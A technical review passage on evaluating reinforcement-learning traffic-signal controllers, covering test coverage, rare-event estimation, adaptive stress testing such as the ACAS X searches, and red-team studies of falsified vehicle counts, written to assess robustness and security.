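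Running all 9.8 million cases in the grid would solve that problem but would still miss everything between the steps. In the example, with 900 cars an hour, traffic spills back after the road has been blocked for eight minutes. A tester who tries blockages of 5 and 20 minutes learns only that the limit lies somewhere between them. Testers can also easily inflate the coverage percentage by using fewer values per parameter. With two values instead of five, they can report 100 per cent coverage after only 1,024 runs.

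Counting the recorded incidents that were replayed leaves out events nobody recorded, and counting the listed hazards that were tested leaves out hazards no expert thought of. The number of simulated hours can be the least informative figure, since most of those hours may be uneventful. None of these figures accounts for a parameter that was never listed. Menzel and colleagues concede that systematically combining parameter values does not in itself give a meaningful measure of coverage.

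Timing is also easy to overlook. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019) simulated detectors that fail at random and report an empty road. In two scenarios the detectors were out for about a sixth of the time, but outages lasted ten times longer in one than in the other. When a fault took out all the detectors for a phase, average travel time under one version of their controller was 355 seconds with short outages and 437 seconds with long ones, though the results for long outages varied a lot. A coverage figure based on the share of time with faults would not distinguish between the two scenarios.

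### T-REX and its five networks

Nguyen and colleagues used T-REX to compare four RL methods on five simulated road networks: an artificial grid of 16 junctions and four modelled on Cologne and Ingolstadt. Each run simulates an hour of traffic. In the incident runs, two blockages appear at random places and times. Drivers may hear about them from the radio, roadside signs or their phones and choose another route. Those who reach a blockage slow to about 8 km/h.

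In IDQN, the simplest method, each junction learns independently from detailed data about its own lanes. IPPO does the same with a different learning algorithm, of the type Kwesiga and colleagues used. In MPLight, all junctions share one policy that aims to reduce "pressure", the queue on the roads into a junction minus the queue on the roads out of it. In FMA2C, regional managers set goals for the junctions in their area.

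Nguyen and colleagues trained each method five times with different random seeds. They also ran several simple rules for comparison, including fixed-time control and a greedy rule that gives green to the phase with the most approaching vehicles. The table shows average travel times in seconds, first without incidents and then with them, for four of the five networks.

| Network (junctions) | Fixed-time | Greedy | IDQN | IPPO | MPLight | FMA2C |
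|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid (16) | 205 / 214 | 145 / 161 | 146 / 192 | 224 / 271 | 160 / 187 | 216 / 234 |
| Cologne corridor (3) | 76 / 117 | 135 / 158 | 92 / 150 | 115 / 190 | 111 / 179 | 88 / 127 |
| Cologne region (8) | 115 / 129 | 85 / 93 | 86 / 102 | 111 / 178 | 99 / 107 | 98 / 109 |
| Ingolstadt region (21) | 295 / 309 | 302 / 334 | 243 / 263 | 310 / 337 | 285 / 307 | 253 / 282 |

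In the Cologne corridor, MPLight's travel time was 46 per cent longer than fixed-time control's on a normal day and 53 per cent longer with incidents (178.74 seconds against 116.94). The incidents therefore don't explain most of the gap, although Nguyen and colleagues read the result with incidents as a sign that pressure-based control copes badly with sudden disruption. A likelier explanation is that the network is a short line of three junctions, where a good fixed plan lets cars meet one green light after another and leaves a learning controller little to improve.

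The Ingolstadt region is larger and less regular. IDQN was 15 per cent faster than fixed-time control there even with incidents (263.05 seconds against 309.06), compared with 18 per cent faster on a normal day.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of network. In the grid and the Cologne region, the greedy rule beat every RL method, with and without incidents. A study that compared IDQN only with fixed-time control would have reported a clear success for RL in both networks.

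The RL figures also overstate the performance a city could expect from an installed controller, because they come from each method's best stretch of training (ten consecutive runs for IDQN and MPLight, and a hundred for the other two).

Nguyen and colleagues also measured how much travel time changes from one training run to the next, as a sign of unstable learning. For IDQN on the grid, the typical change rose from about 3 seconds to about 29 seconds when incidents were added to training. But the incidents also differ from run to run. Travel times under max-pressure, a fixed rule that does not learn, had a spread of about 20 seconds across test runs with incidents, and a spread that large means two random runs typically differ by about 28 seconds. Chance differences between incidents could therefore explain nearly all of the apparent instability.

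### Does training on incidents help?

For a fairer test, Nguyen and colleagues ran trained controllers from three methods, leaving out IPPO, on new traffic without further training. Some controllers had trained with incidents and some without. In the four networks above, training with incidents improved results under incidents in six of the twelve comparisons and worsened them in the other six.

Some differences were large. In the Ingolstadt region, IDQN averaged 453 seconds under incidents if it had trained with them and 285 if it had not. The 453 seconds also cast doubt on the 263 from the best stretch of training. Harsher incidents in the test can explain only a little of the gap between 263 and 453, since max-pressure took only 8 per cent longer in the test than in the earlier comparison.

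Nguyen and colleagues conclude that training on incidents does not help unless the controller has explicit information about them. Their experiments support the claim that training without this information does not help. They did not test a controller that had the information, so the claim that it would make training useful is still a hypothesis. It is plausible, because a controller that only counts vehicles cannot distinguish a lane that is empty because a van blocks it further back from a lane that nobody wants to use.

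Rodrigues and Azevedo, who later also worked on T-REX, had found the opposite in 2019. At their single simulated junction, a controller trained without incidents did much worse when part of one approach was blocked, and in extreme cases travel time almost tripled. When the controller was trained with the blockage, travel time was 250 seconds, compared with 322 under actuated control and 395 under fixed-time control. The controller had no input that identified the incident.

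The two results are compatible. In Rodrigues and Azevedo's 2019 experiment, the blockage was in the same place at the same time in every run, so the controller could learn a response to that one event from the queues alone. T-REX varies where its incidents occur. The 2019 experiment showed that an RL controller can learn to handle a particular incident, which is useful for planned roadworks but is little evidence of how it would handle the next crash.

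In their experiments, the RL controller's advantage also depended heavily on the kind of disruption. On a normal day, its travel time was 33 per cent below that of actuated control. The advantage was 22 per cent with the blocked lanes and only 4 per cent when a crowd left an event near the junction. A controller can only divide up the available green time, which makes little difference when every approach needs more of it than it can get.

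### Training on varied demand

Kwesiga and colleagues kept demand between about 50 and 105 per cent of the junction's capacity, because under heavier demand both reinforcement learning and actuated control behave much like fixed-time control. Their 11 to 32 per cent reduction in delay therefore applies to an ordinary busy day without incidents. They did not test most of the conditions in which queues spill back.

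Within those limits, Kwesiga and colleagues tested robustness carefully, comparing two controllers on traffic patterns that neither had met in training. One had been trained on a single pattern of origins and destinations, called A, and the other on three, A, B and C. An index of dissimilarity, which is 0 for identical patterns, measured how far each new pattern was from the training data. The two controllers did about equally well on pattern E, which was close to A, at 0.216. On pattern D, the furthest from A at 0.603, the controller trained only on A did worse than actuated control on the eastbound approach, where demand had changed most, while the controller trained on three patterns still beat actuated control on most movements. This was a demanding comparison because the actuated timings had been tuned specifically for pattern D.

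The second controller may have done better because it had trained on a pattern similar to D, rather than because its training was more varied. One of the added training patterns, B, was much closer to D than A was, at 0.349. Telling the two explanations apart would require training a controller on B alone.

After varied training, the controller also did slightly worse than actuated control on pattern D for two left turns with only 60 vehicles an hour each, a weakness that can't be seen in an average. Its reward adds up the delay of all vehicles, so it gains little reward by serving a movement that few people use.

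### Recovery after a disruption

T-REX is better suited to studying how congestion builds up than how it clears. A blockage can start as late as 40 minutes into the one-hour run. If the duration setting of 0.029 is a rate per minute, blockages last about 34 minutes on average, and roughly a third are still in place when the run ends.

In *Traffic Signal Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning Toward Enhanced Resilience*, Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how road networks recover from disruption. They simulated two standard research networks, based on Sioux Falls and Anaheim, and reduced the capacity of selected roads by 25, 50 or 75 per cent. In their model, drivers change their routes and departure times from one round to the next in response to the delays they have experienced. A round is one cycle of adjustment and does not correspond to a calendar day. A network has recovered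 when these adjustments settle down, possibly into a new pattern.

The controller's reward includes the cumulative gap between the network's disrupted and normal performance, called the relative area index. A 20 per cent loss for ten rounds counts the same as a 10 per cent loss for twenty. According to HEP Journals' *AI-enabled traffic signals help urban road networks recover faster from disruption* (2026), a summary from the journal's publisher, the network settled after 38 rounds under this controller in one severe case at three-armed junctions in Sioux Falls, compared with 59 under fixed-time control. The best conventional method, which adjusts green times so that all approaches are equally close to capacity, took 49. In severe cases on that network, the index was 24 to 69 per cent lower with the AI controller than with the conventional methods.

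The index favours the RL controller somewhat, because the controller was trained to reduce it. Xiang and colleagues checked this in one severe case by training controllers with other rewards. Rewarding only low travel cost gave an index of 5.55 and took 38 rounds, while rewarding the index itself gave 4.71 and took 32. The choice of reward therefore accounts for part of the gain, but even the controller trained on travel cost had an index 10 per cent below the best of the three conventional methods. Those methods did not include actuated control or a greedy rule, and the greedy rule beat RL in two of the T-REX networks.

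The controller also received each road's current capacity as an input, so unlike the T-REX controllers, it had direct information about the disruption. This fits the hypothesis of Nguyen and colleagues, though the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it. On a real street, detectors count vehicles, so someone would have to work out from the counts, a camera or a phone call that a road had just lost three quarters of its capacity.

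## Stress tests that search for failures

A search program can use the result of one run to choose the next, which is impossible when a tester fixes all the runs in advance. If a blocked lane brings a simulated network close to gridlock, the program tries more runs with blocked lanes and may reach a collapse that random runs would almost never produce.

### Whether, how and how often

A tester may want to know whether a system can fail at all, what its most likely failure is, or how often it fails. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between trying to prove that no failure exists (verification), looking for any failing run (falsification), and calculating a failure rate (estimation).

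Verification gives the strongest result, a proof, but it requires a model written in a formal language and full access to that model. It works well for checking that two conflicting traffic movements never get a green light together, because a junction has few combinations of lamps, but poorly for a neural network that controls hundreds of cars. Falsification, which searches for failures, needs only a working simulator, so it works on much larger systems. However, a search that finds no failure proves very little, because it may have missed the scenarios that cause one.

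Enough cars will jam any street, so showing that a road network can fail is of little use. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example from driving, in which an oncoming car swerves into your lane at the last moment and no software could avoid the crash. An engineer needs to know which failures are likely in order to decide what to fix, and a city deciding whether to install the controller also needs to know how often they happen.

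### Ten million runs

Suppose a network gridlocks in one simulated rush hour in 100,000. The obvious way to measure this is to simulate many random rush hours and count, which statisticians call Monte Carlo estimation. If $p$ is the true failure probability and $N$ the number of runs, the typical error of the estimate, as a fraction of $p$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{pN}}$$

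The product $pN$ is the expected number of failures. Getting the error down to 10 per cent therefore requires about 100 failures, which would take 10 million runs. At one minute per run, a single computer would need 19 years. Even then, the estimate would be off by more than 10 per cent about a third of the time. Reducing that to one time in twenty would take about 38 million runs.

The method also gets slower as the system gets better. A controller that fails ten times less often needs ten times as many runs.

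### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. Let $p(x)$ be the real probability of a set of conditions $x$, and let $I(x)$ be 1 if the system fails under those conditions and 0 if it does not. The tester draws conditions from an altered distribution $q(x)$ instead. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ changes nothing in the sum:

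$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_x I(x)\,p(x) = \sum_x I(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)$$

The right-hand side is an average over runs drawn from $q$, in which each failure has weight $p(x)/q(x)$. A failure that the tester made a thousand times more likely has a weight of 1/1000.

For example, a network might gridlock whenever a lane is blocked and a detector is broken in the same hour. In reality a lane is blocked in one hour in 1,000 and a detector is broken in one hour in 100, independently of each other, so both happen in one hour in 100,000. In the simulator, the tester blocks the lane in half of all runs and breaks the detector in a fifth. Now one run in ten fails, and every failure has the same weight:

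$$\frac{0.001}{0.5}\times\frac{0.01}{0.2} = 0.0001$$

With equal weights, the only uncertainty is how many runs fail. Replacing $p$ with 0.1 in the error formula gives an error of $3/\sqrt{N}$, or 10 per cent at 900 runs. About 90 of those runs fail, so the estimate is about 90 × 0.0001 / 900, which is the correct answer of one in 100,000. The work takes 15 hours instead of 19 years.

The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the same network also gridlocks when a water main bursts, which happens in one hour in 100,000, or about once in 11 years. The true failure probability is now two in 100,000. If the tester includes burst mains but simulates them at their real frequency, 99 out of 100 tests of 900 runs will contain no burst main. In those tests, the estimate will be about half the true value, but its calculated error will still be only 10 per cent.

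In about one attempt in 280, a main bursts in a run with no blocked lane and no broken detector. That failure has a weight of about 2.5, roughly 25,000 times that of the other failures, and it pushes the estimate to about 140 times the true value. The method is still correct when averaged over endless attempts, but someone who makes only one attempt could get an estimate this far off.

A tester can detect uneven weights by dividing the square of their sum by the sum of their squares. For 90 equal weights, the result is 90. If one weight is a thousand times the others, the result is about 1.2, which means the estimate depends almost entirely on one failure. This check can't detect a burst main that never appeared in the runs, and if $q$ gives burst mains a probability of zero, more runs won't produce one.

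### Neural bridge sampling

Sinha and colleagues developed a way to find a good altered distribution without knowing the failures beforehand. It needs a measure of safety $f(x)$ that falls as a run gets closer to failure, such as the free space left on a critical road, and a threshold $\gamma$ at which the run counts as failed. Each stage makes safe runs rarer:

$$\rho_k(x) = \rho_0(x)\,e^{-\beta_k \max(f(x)-\gamma,\;0)}$$

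Here $\rho_0$ is the real distribution. A failed run keeps its full weight. With $\beta_k = 1$, a run that misses failure by 0.1 keeps 90 per cent of its weight, and one that misses by 3 keeps only 5 per cent. As $\beta_k$ rises from stage to stage, the program moves from ordinary runs to near misses and then to failures.

At each stage, the method estimates the ratio by which the total weight has shrunk. It multiplies these ratios and applies a final correction to get the failure probability. For example, five stages that each reduce the weight to a tenth give a probability of one in 100,000. Estimating the probability of a failure ten times rarer takes roughly one more stage, whereas plain Monte Carlo would need ten times as many runs. A neural network reshapes the samples so that neighbouring stages overlap more, which reduces the error in each ratio.

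Sinha and colleagues applied the method to rocket design and autonomous navigation, among other problems, and report that it beat competing techniques. Using it on traffic would take some extra work because it needs the gradient of $f$ (how safety changes when each condition changes slightly), which traffic simulators do not normally supply. The method also assumes that the tester knows the real distribution of conditions, so it does not protect against events that nobody listed, such as a burst main.

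### A tester trained by reinforcement learning

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. It uses a reinforcement-learning agent to make the system under test fail. The agent controls the disturbances, which are conditions outside the system's control, such as wind, sensor noise or other people's behaviour.

At each step of a run, the agent chooses a disturbance and the simulator moves forward. The simulator returns the probability of that disturbance and a signal that shows whether the system has failed. If the run ends without a failure, it also returns the miss distance $d$, a measure of how close the run came to one. Lee and colleagues use this reward:

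$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without failure} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at each earlier step} \end{cases}$$

where $R_E$ is zero or positive and $p(x \mid s)$ is the probability of disturbance $x$ in state $s$. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among failing runs the agent earns most from the likeliest.

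For example, if $R_E = 0$, a three-step run that uses disturbances with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01 and ends in failure scores −6.0. Another three-step run that fails after three disturbances of probability 0.1 scores −6.9 because it is less likely. A third run uses three disturbances of probability 0.9 and ends without a failure, with two aircraft passing 500 feet apart. It scores −500.3, so the agent learns to prefer the failures. If the programmer had entered the miss distance in miles, the third run would score −0.4, and the agent would learn to prefer runs without failures.

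Lee and colleagues trained the agent with Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in game-playing programs. The program keeps a tree of the disturbances it has tried. At a point it has reached before, it favours disturbances that have led to high rewards, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried, and occasionally adds a new one. When it reaches a new point, it finishes the run with random disturbances. It then updates the value of every choice along the way and starts again.

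The agent can work without access to the system's internal state. Lee and colleagues had only a compiled program that did not expose this state, so their agent chose seeds for the simulator's random-number generator. Using the same seeds reproduces the same run, which also lets developers replay any failure.

### The search on ACAS X

Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace TCAS, the device on airliners that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They took the starting positions for two-aircraft encounters from a statistical model based on radar data. The simulated pilots always obeyed the system's instructions, five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one.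 The agent controlled how the pilots flew when no instruction was in force.

With 2,000 runs per encounter, the search found a failure in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. Plain Monte Carlo found none in the same computing time. The 18 per cent is the search's success rate and is almost no guide to how often ACAS X fails, because the encounters started in dangerous positions and the search then picked the worst manoeuvres. For the failure rate, Lee and colleagues cite simulations at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. In one set of nearly six million encounters, aircraft came close enough to count as a failure in about one encounter in 5,700 with a later version of ACAS X and one in 4,600 with TCAS.

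Several failures depended on timing. In one, ACAS X told a pilot to climb while the other aircraft was still below. During the five seconds before the pilot reacted, the two aircraft crossed in altitude, so the climb brought them closer together. Other failures required manoeuvres that real pilots almost never make, such as a sudden dive towards a passing aircraft.

With three aircraft, the search found failures in 25 of 100 encounters, including one kind that cannot occur with two. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs while the other descends. In a group of three, an aircraft can receive contradictory messages from the other two. Usually this happens to only one aircraft, which stays level while the others fly around it. In this kind of failure, it happened to all three, and they received identical instructions and kept converging without gaining vertical separation.

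The developers already knew about this problem. The agent's success therefore shows that the search can find a real interaction failure without prior information about it, but it is weaker evidence that the search can find failures that experts would miss. The simulator's sensors were perfect, so the search could not find any failure that starts with a bad reading.

Lee and colleagues also used a variant that runs two systems side by side with the same seeds and rewards the agent when one fails and the other does not. Over 2,700 encounters, the agent found 28 runs in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only TCAS failed. The 28 runs came from only 10 starting positions and the 39 from 22, so there were fewer independent cases than the totals suggest, but the comparison agrees with the larger simulations. In some of the 28 runs, ACAS X had warned later than TCAS. Warning later reduces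 unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to respond when an aircraft is climbing fast, so fixing such a failure would bring back some of those alerts.

A city replacing an actuated controller could use the same variant to look for traffic that jams under the new controller but not the old one. Kwesiga and colleagues found a mild case by choosing an unfamiliar demand pattern by hand.

Adaptive stress testing also works when the system takes all its inputs at once. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested software that turns a complete flight plan into a path for the aircraft. Their agent chose the waypoints one at a time, but the software ran only after the plan was complete, which saved computing time. They also included the severity of a failure in the reward. The search found more failures, and more likely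 ones, than plain Monte Carlo. It also outperformed the cross-entropy method, a form of importance sampling that adjusts $q$ after each batch of runs. A traffic-signal test has the same structure if it sets a whole hour of demand in advance.

### Repeated and unavoidable failures

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to road vehicles, using a simulated car with noisy sensors approaching a pedestrian crossing. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) used a similar crossing in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* and described two faults in the method. It tends to find the same failure repeatedly, and it tends to find failures that the car could not have avoided. In one experiment with two cars and two pedestrians, all 25 failures it found were of one type, in which a pedestrian walked up to a car that had already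 stopped.

Both faults follow from the reward. Every failure earns the same $R_E$, so once the agent has found an easy one, it gains nothing by looking for another kind. A pedestrian walking into a stationary car also earns $R_E$, and this collision requires no unlikely sensor error.

Corso and colleagues added a reward for failures unlike those already found. Their program measures the difference between two failing runs by dividing their paths into the same number of segments and averaging the distance between matching segments. With this reward, the search again returned 25 failures. A pedestrian still caused 15 of them, but in four the first car braked too little, and in six the second car followed too closely. The drawback is that the agent no longer aims only for the most likely failure.

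Corso and colleagues used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for safe distances and proper braking, to exclude failures the car could not have avoided. They counted a collision as a failure only if the car had broken these rules for more than a set share of the run. Before this change, most of the collisions were not the car's fault. Afterward, the car had broken the rules in every recorded collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. They tested the two changes separately, so the experiments do not show how well they work together.

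Rules for assigning blame need to be used carefully when testing a fleet. Under these rules, a stopped car is rarely at fault, so the search would have dismissed the San Francisco incident in which an ambulance was blocked.

### Searching for dangerous traffic at signals

*Safety testing and enhancement of urban traffic signals for safe deployment*, a preprint by Zhang, Nassir and colleagues (2026), uses an adversarial deep RL agent to search for patterns of travel demand under which a given signal controller becomes dangerous. The method treats the controller as a black box, so it can test any type of controller.

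Simulated drivers seldom crash, so researchers commonly infer crash risk from surrogate measures of near misses, such as how many seconds two cars were from colliding. Zhang and colleagues combine a surrogate for crash severity with the likelihood of each demand pattern, based on more than 11 years of traffic volumes recorded at signals. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a pattern with severity 8 that occurs in one hour in 1,000 adds 0.008 to the expected risk, while a pattern with severity 2 that occurs in one hour in 20 adds 0.1. The milder pattern therefore deserves attention first, although a search for the worst single hour would find the more severe one.

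Eleven years of data cover only about 96,000 hours, so a pattern that occurs once in 100,000 hours has a 38 per cent chance of not appearing at all. Recorded volumes can also understate demand in the hours when spillback is most likely, because a detector counts only the cars that pass. Once a junction is full, the count stops rising, however long the queue becomes.

When a controller does badly, Zhang and colleagues retrain it with more of the kind of traffic that caused trouble. They report that this consistently lowered the expected risk and worked much better than retraining that ignored the dangerous patterns, though it made traffic flow slightly to modestly worse. They propose requiring controllers to pass this procedure before deployment.

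### Retraining on the failures found

*Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning* shows why such a result should be examined further. In this case study of simulated motorway driving, one RL driving program learned to make another crash, far more effectively than random behaviour did. The researchers then trained the second program further against the first, after which the first could no longer cause a collision.

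The victim may have become a safer driver, or it may have learned to handle only that one attacker. Running the same attacker again cannot show which, because the victim would perform better in either case.

Holding back some of the failures as a final test helps little if they are of the same type as the failures used for training. If a search returns 25 failures of one type, training on 20 and testing on the other five is close to testing on the training data. The tester would have to hold back a whole type of failure, which is possible only if the search found more than one type.

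A better check is to train a new adversary from scratch against the retrained controller, with the same computing budget, and compare the failures it finds with those from the original search. Using a different search method as well can catch failures that the first method misses. Any estimate of the failure rate also needs a new altered distribution, because the old $q$ concentrates runs on conditions that used to cause gridlock. If the retrained controller handles those conditions but fails under others, the estimate will be far too low.

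The old failures can still show whether an update has brought back a known problem. But a controller that has trained on them should get little credit for passing. It also needs a test on ordinary traffic, because retraining can make it perform worse, as training on incidents sometimes did in the T-REX experiments.

### Defining failure for a whole network

A search finds only failures that meet its failure condition. A condition about one car or junction cannot reveal a cascade, because each one may be working properly. *Resilient Cooperative Control of Connected and Automated Mixed Traffic*, a 2026 review, notes that actuated control can remain "locally optimal under regional congestion".

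To search for cascades, the tester has to define failure for the whole network. A junction might count as blocked when an exit road is full and fewer than half the usual number of cars get through. The run would then fail if at least five junctions were blocked at once for ten minutes. For a robotaxi fleet, the condition could be 100 cars waiting for an answer at once. A search guided only by collisions could miss a surge in requests.

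The miss distance needs the same care, because the number of blocked junctions changes only in whole steps and gives the agent little guidance. A smoother measure adds up the five smallest shares of free space, counting only the fullest exit road at each junction. Suppose two runs each end with two junctions blocked, so that two of the five shares are zero. If the other three shares are 60, 80 and 90 per cent in the first run, the sum is 2.3. If they are 5, 10 and 10 per cent in the second, the sum is 0.25, which signals to the agent that this run was nearly a collapse.

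Five blocked junctions may still be ordinary congestion in five places. To find out whether one failure caused the others, the tester can run the same hour twice, with and without the initial fault. If eight junctions block with the fault and six without, the fault accounts for two. The side-by-side simulators that Lee and colleagues used to compare ACAS X with TCAS suit this well, and the agent's reward can be the difference between the two runs. The same seed may produce different random events once the runs diverge, so the tester should repeat each pair with several seeds.

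Unavoidable failures are a bigger problem in testing networks than in testing cars, because an agent that controls demand can send in more traffic than the streets can carry under any controller. The likelihood term discourages this only if the demand model is realistic in the extremes. The tester can instead count only the collapses that another controller, such as a fixed-time plan, avoids under the same conditions. This filter is useful for improving a controller but not for emergency planning, because a city also needs to know when every controller would fail.

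A subtler error arises when failures share a common cause. If the simulator treats signal failures as independent, each with a probability of one in 1,000, the probability of forty signals failing together is $10^{-120}$, and an agent rewarded more for finding likely failures will avoid that scenario. But a storm that cuts power to all forty might come every ten years. The simulator needs to model the storm as a single disturbance with its own probability, or the search will miss one of the most realistic ways for the network to collapse.

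Some recent work already measures failure at this level but does not search for it. The T-REX framework places blockages at random, and Xiang and colleagues chose which roads to damage themselves. HEP Journals suggests that their framework could support contingency planning and tests on digital twins. One way to do that would be to let an adversary choose the damaged roads and reward it for increasing the total loss of network performance. The adversary should soon learn to pick busy roads, which should cause greater losses than random placement.

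Computing time limits how much searching a city could do. At one minute of computing per simulated hour, a search with 2,000 one-hour runs takes 33 hours, and repeating it from 100 different starting conditions takes more than four months on one computer. The searches are independent, so a tester can run them in parallel, as Kwesiga and colleagues did with the simulations that trained their controller.

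## Red-team scenarios with a deliberate adversary

In a red-team scenario, testers act as an intelligent adversary who chooses the most damaging inputs, whereas the searches described so far look for failures that arise by chance. The adversary has a goal, can reach only part of the system, and tries something else when an attempt fails.

### Effort instead of likelihood

In the earlier example, a network gridlocks when a lane is blocked and a detector is broken in the same hour. By chance, this happens in one hour in 100,000, or about once in 11 years. An adversary who can falsify the detector's readings only has to wait for a blocked lane, which occurs in one hour in 1,000, or about once every six weeks. The adversary can also ignore a blockage at 3 a.m. and wait for one in the evening peak.

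Because an adversary can cause detector faults deliberately, their natural frequency no longer measures the risk. It can also mislead a search program. Adaptive stress testing rewards likely disturbances, which steers it away from conditions that rarely arise on their own but that an adversary could create at will.

In red-team scenarios, testers ask how much harm an adversary can do with a given amount of access, knowledge and effort. *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks as a Multi-Stage Security Game* (Laszka, Abbas and colleagues, 2018) describes how, during a 2006 strike by Los Angeles traffic engineers, two disgruntled employees allegedly got into the control system and changed the signals at four junctions. Long queues formed at the airport and other key places. Random faults at four junctions would probably have done much less damage.

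### The parts of a scenario

The table sets out a red-team scenario for a city's signals, with invented details.

| Part | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the adversary wants to happen | Block the roads around a hospital |
| Access | What the adversary can see and alter | Vehicle counts at some junctions, but not the signals themselves |
| Knowledge | What the adversary knows about the system | The street map and what anyone can see from the pavement |
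| Budget | How much the adversary can do | Four junctions for one hour |
| Stopping rule | When the test ends | Five blocked junctions, or 200 failed attempts |
| Measure of harm | How testers score the result | Extra hours of travel and the longest ambulance delay |

A red-team result means little without details of the adversary's access and number of attempts. An adversary with unlimited access can jam traffic in any city, and one who gives up after three attempts may miss an obvious weakness.

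Laszka and colleagues measure harm as extra congestion over time. In their model, a defender first decides how sensitive the attack detectors should be. The attacker then takes over a limited number of signals, and the defender, on noticing, retimes the others. The conflict monitors still work, so the attacker can cause queues but cannot directly cause collisions. The attacker's gain is

$$G = (T_A - T)\,\Delta_D + (T_M - T)\,\Delta_M$$

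where $T$ can stand for the number of vehicles on the road in normal operation, $T_A$ for the number during the attack and $T_M$ for the number after the retiming. $\Delta_D$ is the time until detection and $\Delta_M$ the time from then until normal operation returns.

Suppose a network normally has 2,000 vehicles on it. An attack raises this to 2,600 for an hour, and retiming then holds it at 2,200 for three hours. The attack adds 600 vehicle-hours before retiming and 600 after, for a total of 1,200. Detecting it in half the time would save 300 of them. But if this requires a more sensitive detector that raises one extra false alarm a day, and each takes two hours to investigate, staff would spend an extra 730 hours a year on false alarms. Laszka and colleagues warn that, because attacks are rare, the burden of investigating false alarms may outweigh the benefit of early detection.

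### False vehicle counts in Minnesota

In *Cybersecurity of next-generation traffic signal control with CAVs*, Stern and Kiani (2026) tested how false vehicle counts affect a reinforcement-learning (RL) controller. They simulated four junctions in Hennepin County, Minnesota, using county data for 45 minutes each of peak and off-peak traffic. A separate RL controller ran each junction, based on counts of arriving and departing vehicles. They compared these controllers with a fixed-time plan calculated with Webster's method, a standard formula for signal timings.

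Stern and Kiani then added false vehicles to the counts at all four junctions, at five levels of severity with ten runs each. In off-peak traffic, the RL controllers left fewer vehicles standing than the fixed plan did when the data was unaltered, but their performance worsened as the false counts grew. At the peak, demand was too high for any controller to keep traffic stable. RL still generally did better than the fixed plan with unaltered data, but false counts degraded its performance significantly. The paper presents these results in graphs without percentages, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size.

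The fixed plan, which never reads the counts, was unaffected.

The study may exaggerate how fragile RL control is. The controllers trained for only ten episodes of 200 steps each, far fewer than is usual for RL signal control. A controller trained so briefly may perform badly on any unfamiliar input. On the other hand, Stern and Kiani drew the false counts at random, so their experiment resembles a stress test more than an attack by someone who picks the worst numbers.

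### One junction in Cologne

Random and deliberate false data can have very different effects. Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, simulated a junction in Cologne where an RL controller kept the average wait to 5.3 seconds. Their adversary could falsify data for only one approach and had no access to the controller's software. The table shows the average wait in seconds under two limits on the amount of false data.

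| False data | Up to 10 vehicles per lane | Up to 20 vehicles per lane |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.8 | 16.2 |
| Deliberately chosen | 15.4 | 27.2 |

Keeping the controller's software secret is a weak defence. In a separate comparison at the lower limit, an adversary with full knowledge of the neural network raised the wait to 17.0 seconds, only slightly more than the 16.4 seconds caused by an adversary without that knowledge. *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal Control* (2020) also concludes that an attacker may do significant damage without knowing the control logic.

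The average also obscures differences between approaches. At the lower limit, the wait on the falsified approach fell slightly, from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds, while the wait on the other approaches rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds. A measure of harm should therefore include the wait on the worst-affected approach.

This controller was more fragile than most. When Saleh and colleagues trained five others in the same way, the lower limit raised their average wait from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds. All five got worse, but the study covers only one junction, so it cannot show whether the queues would have spread to the next.

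### Attacks on a network of vehicles

In *Cybersecurity Testbed for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CAVs)*, Ukkusuri, Cardenas and colleagues (2025) set out to simulate how cyberattacks spread through a city's traffic. The team, from Purdue, Clemson and other US universities, linked a simulator of whole road networks to a more detailed one of individual vehicles and their sensors, which lets them follow a disturbance from one car to the streets around it.

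In several tests, the effects spread beyond the vehicles under attack. When an adversary disrupted a platoon of automated cars, congestion reached other parts of the network and fewer of the 100 background vehicles arrived at their destinations. A car that received false safety messages braked abruptly, and nine human-driven cars behind it slowed in turn. False ride requests drew idle taxis towards one zone, leaving fewer for real passengers elsewhere.

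In another attack, false data made major crossings into Manhattan look congested to 200 vehicles travelling from John F. Kennedy airport, but caused no significant delay. This is weak evidence that such attacks are harmless, since 200 vehicles would hardly fill the alternative routes. Diverting several thousand could overload another bridge, as in the three-bridge example.

The main demonstration of the joined simulators covered 1,000 trips in ten simulated minutes, far less traffic than a real city has. Ukkusuri and colleagues describe the attacks as proofs of concept and leave systematic measurement over repeated runs to future work. Their work shows ways an attack can spread, but not how far or how often it would spread in a real city.

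### What extra data costs

A controller that reads more data can respond better to traffic, but it also gives an adversary more to falsify. Most studies measure only the benefit. Kwesiga and colleagues, for example, leave imperfect data and sensor failures to future work, so they report how much delay their controller saves on a normal day, but not on a day with bad data.

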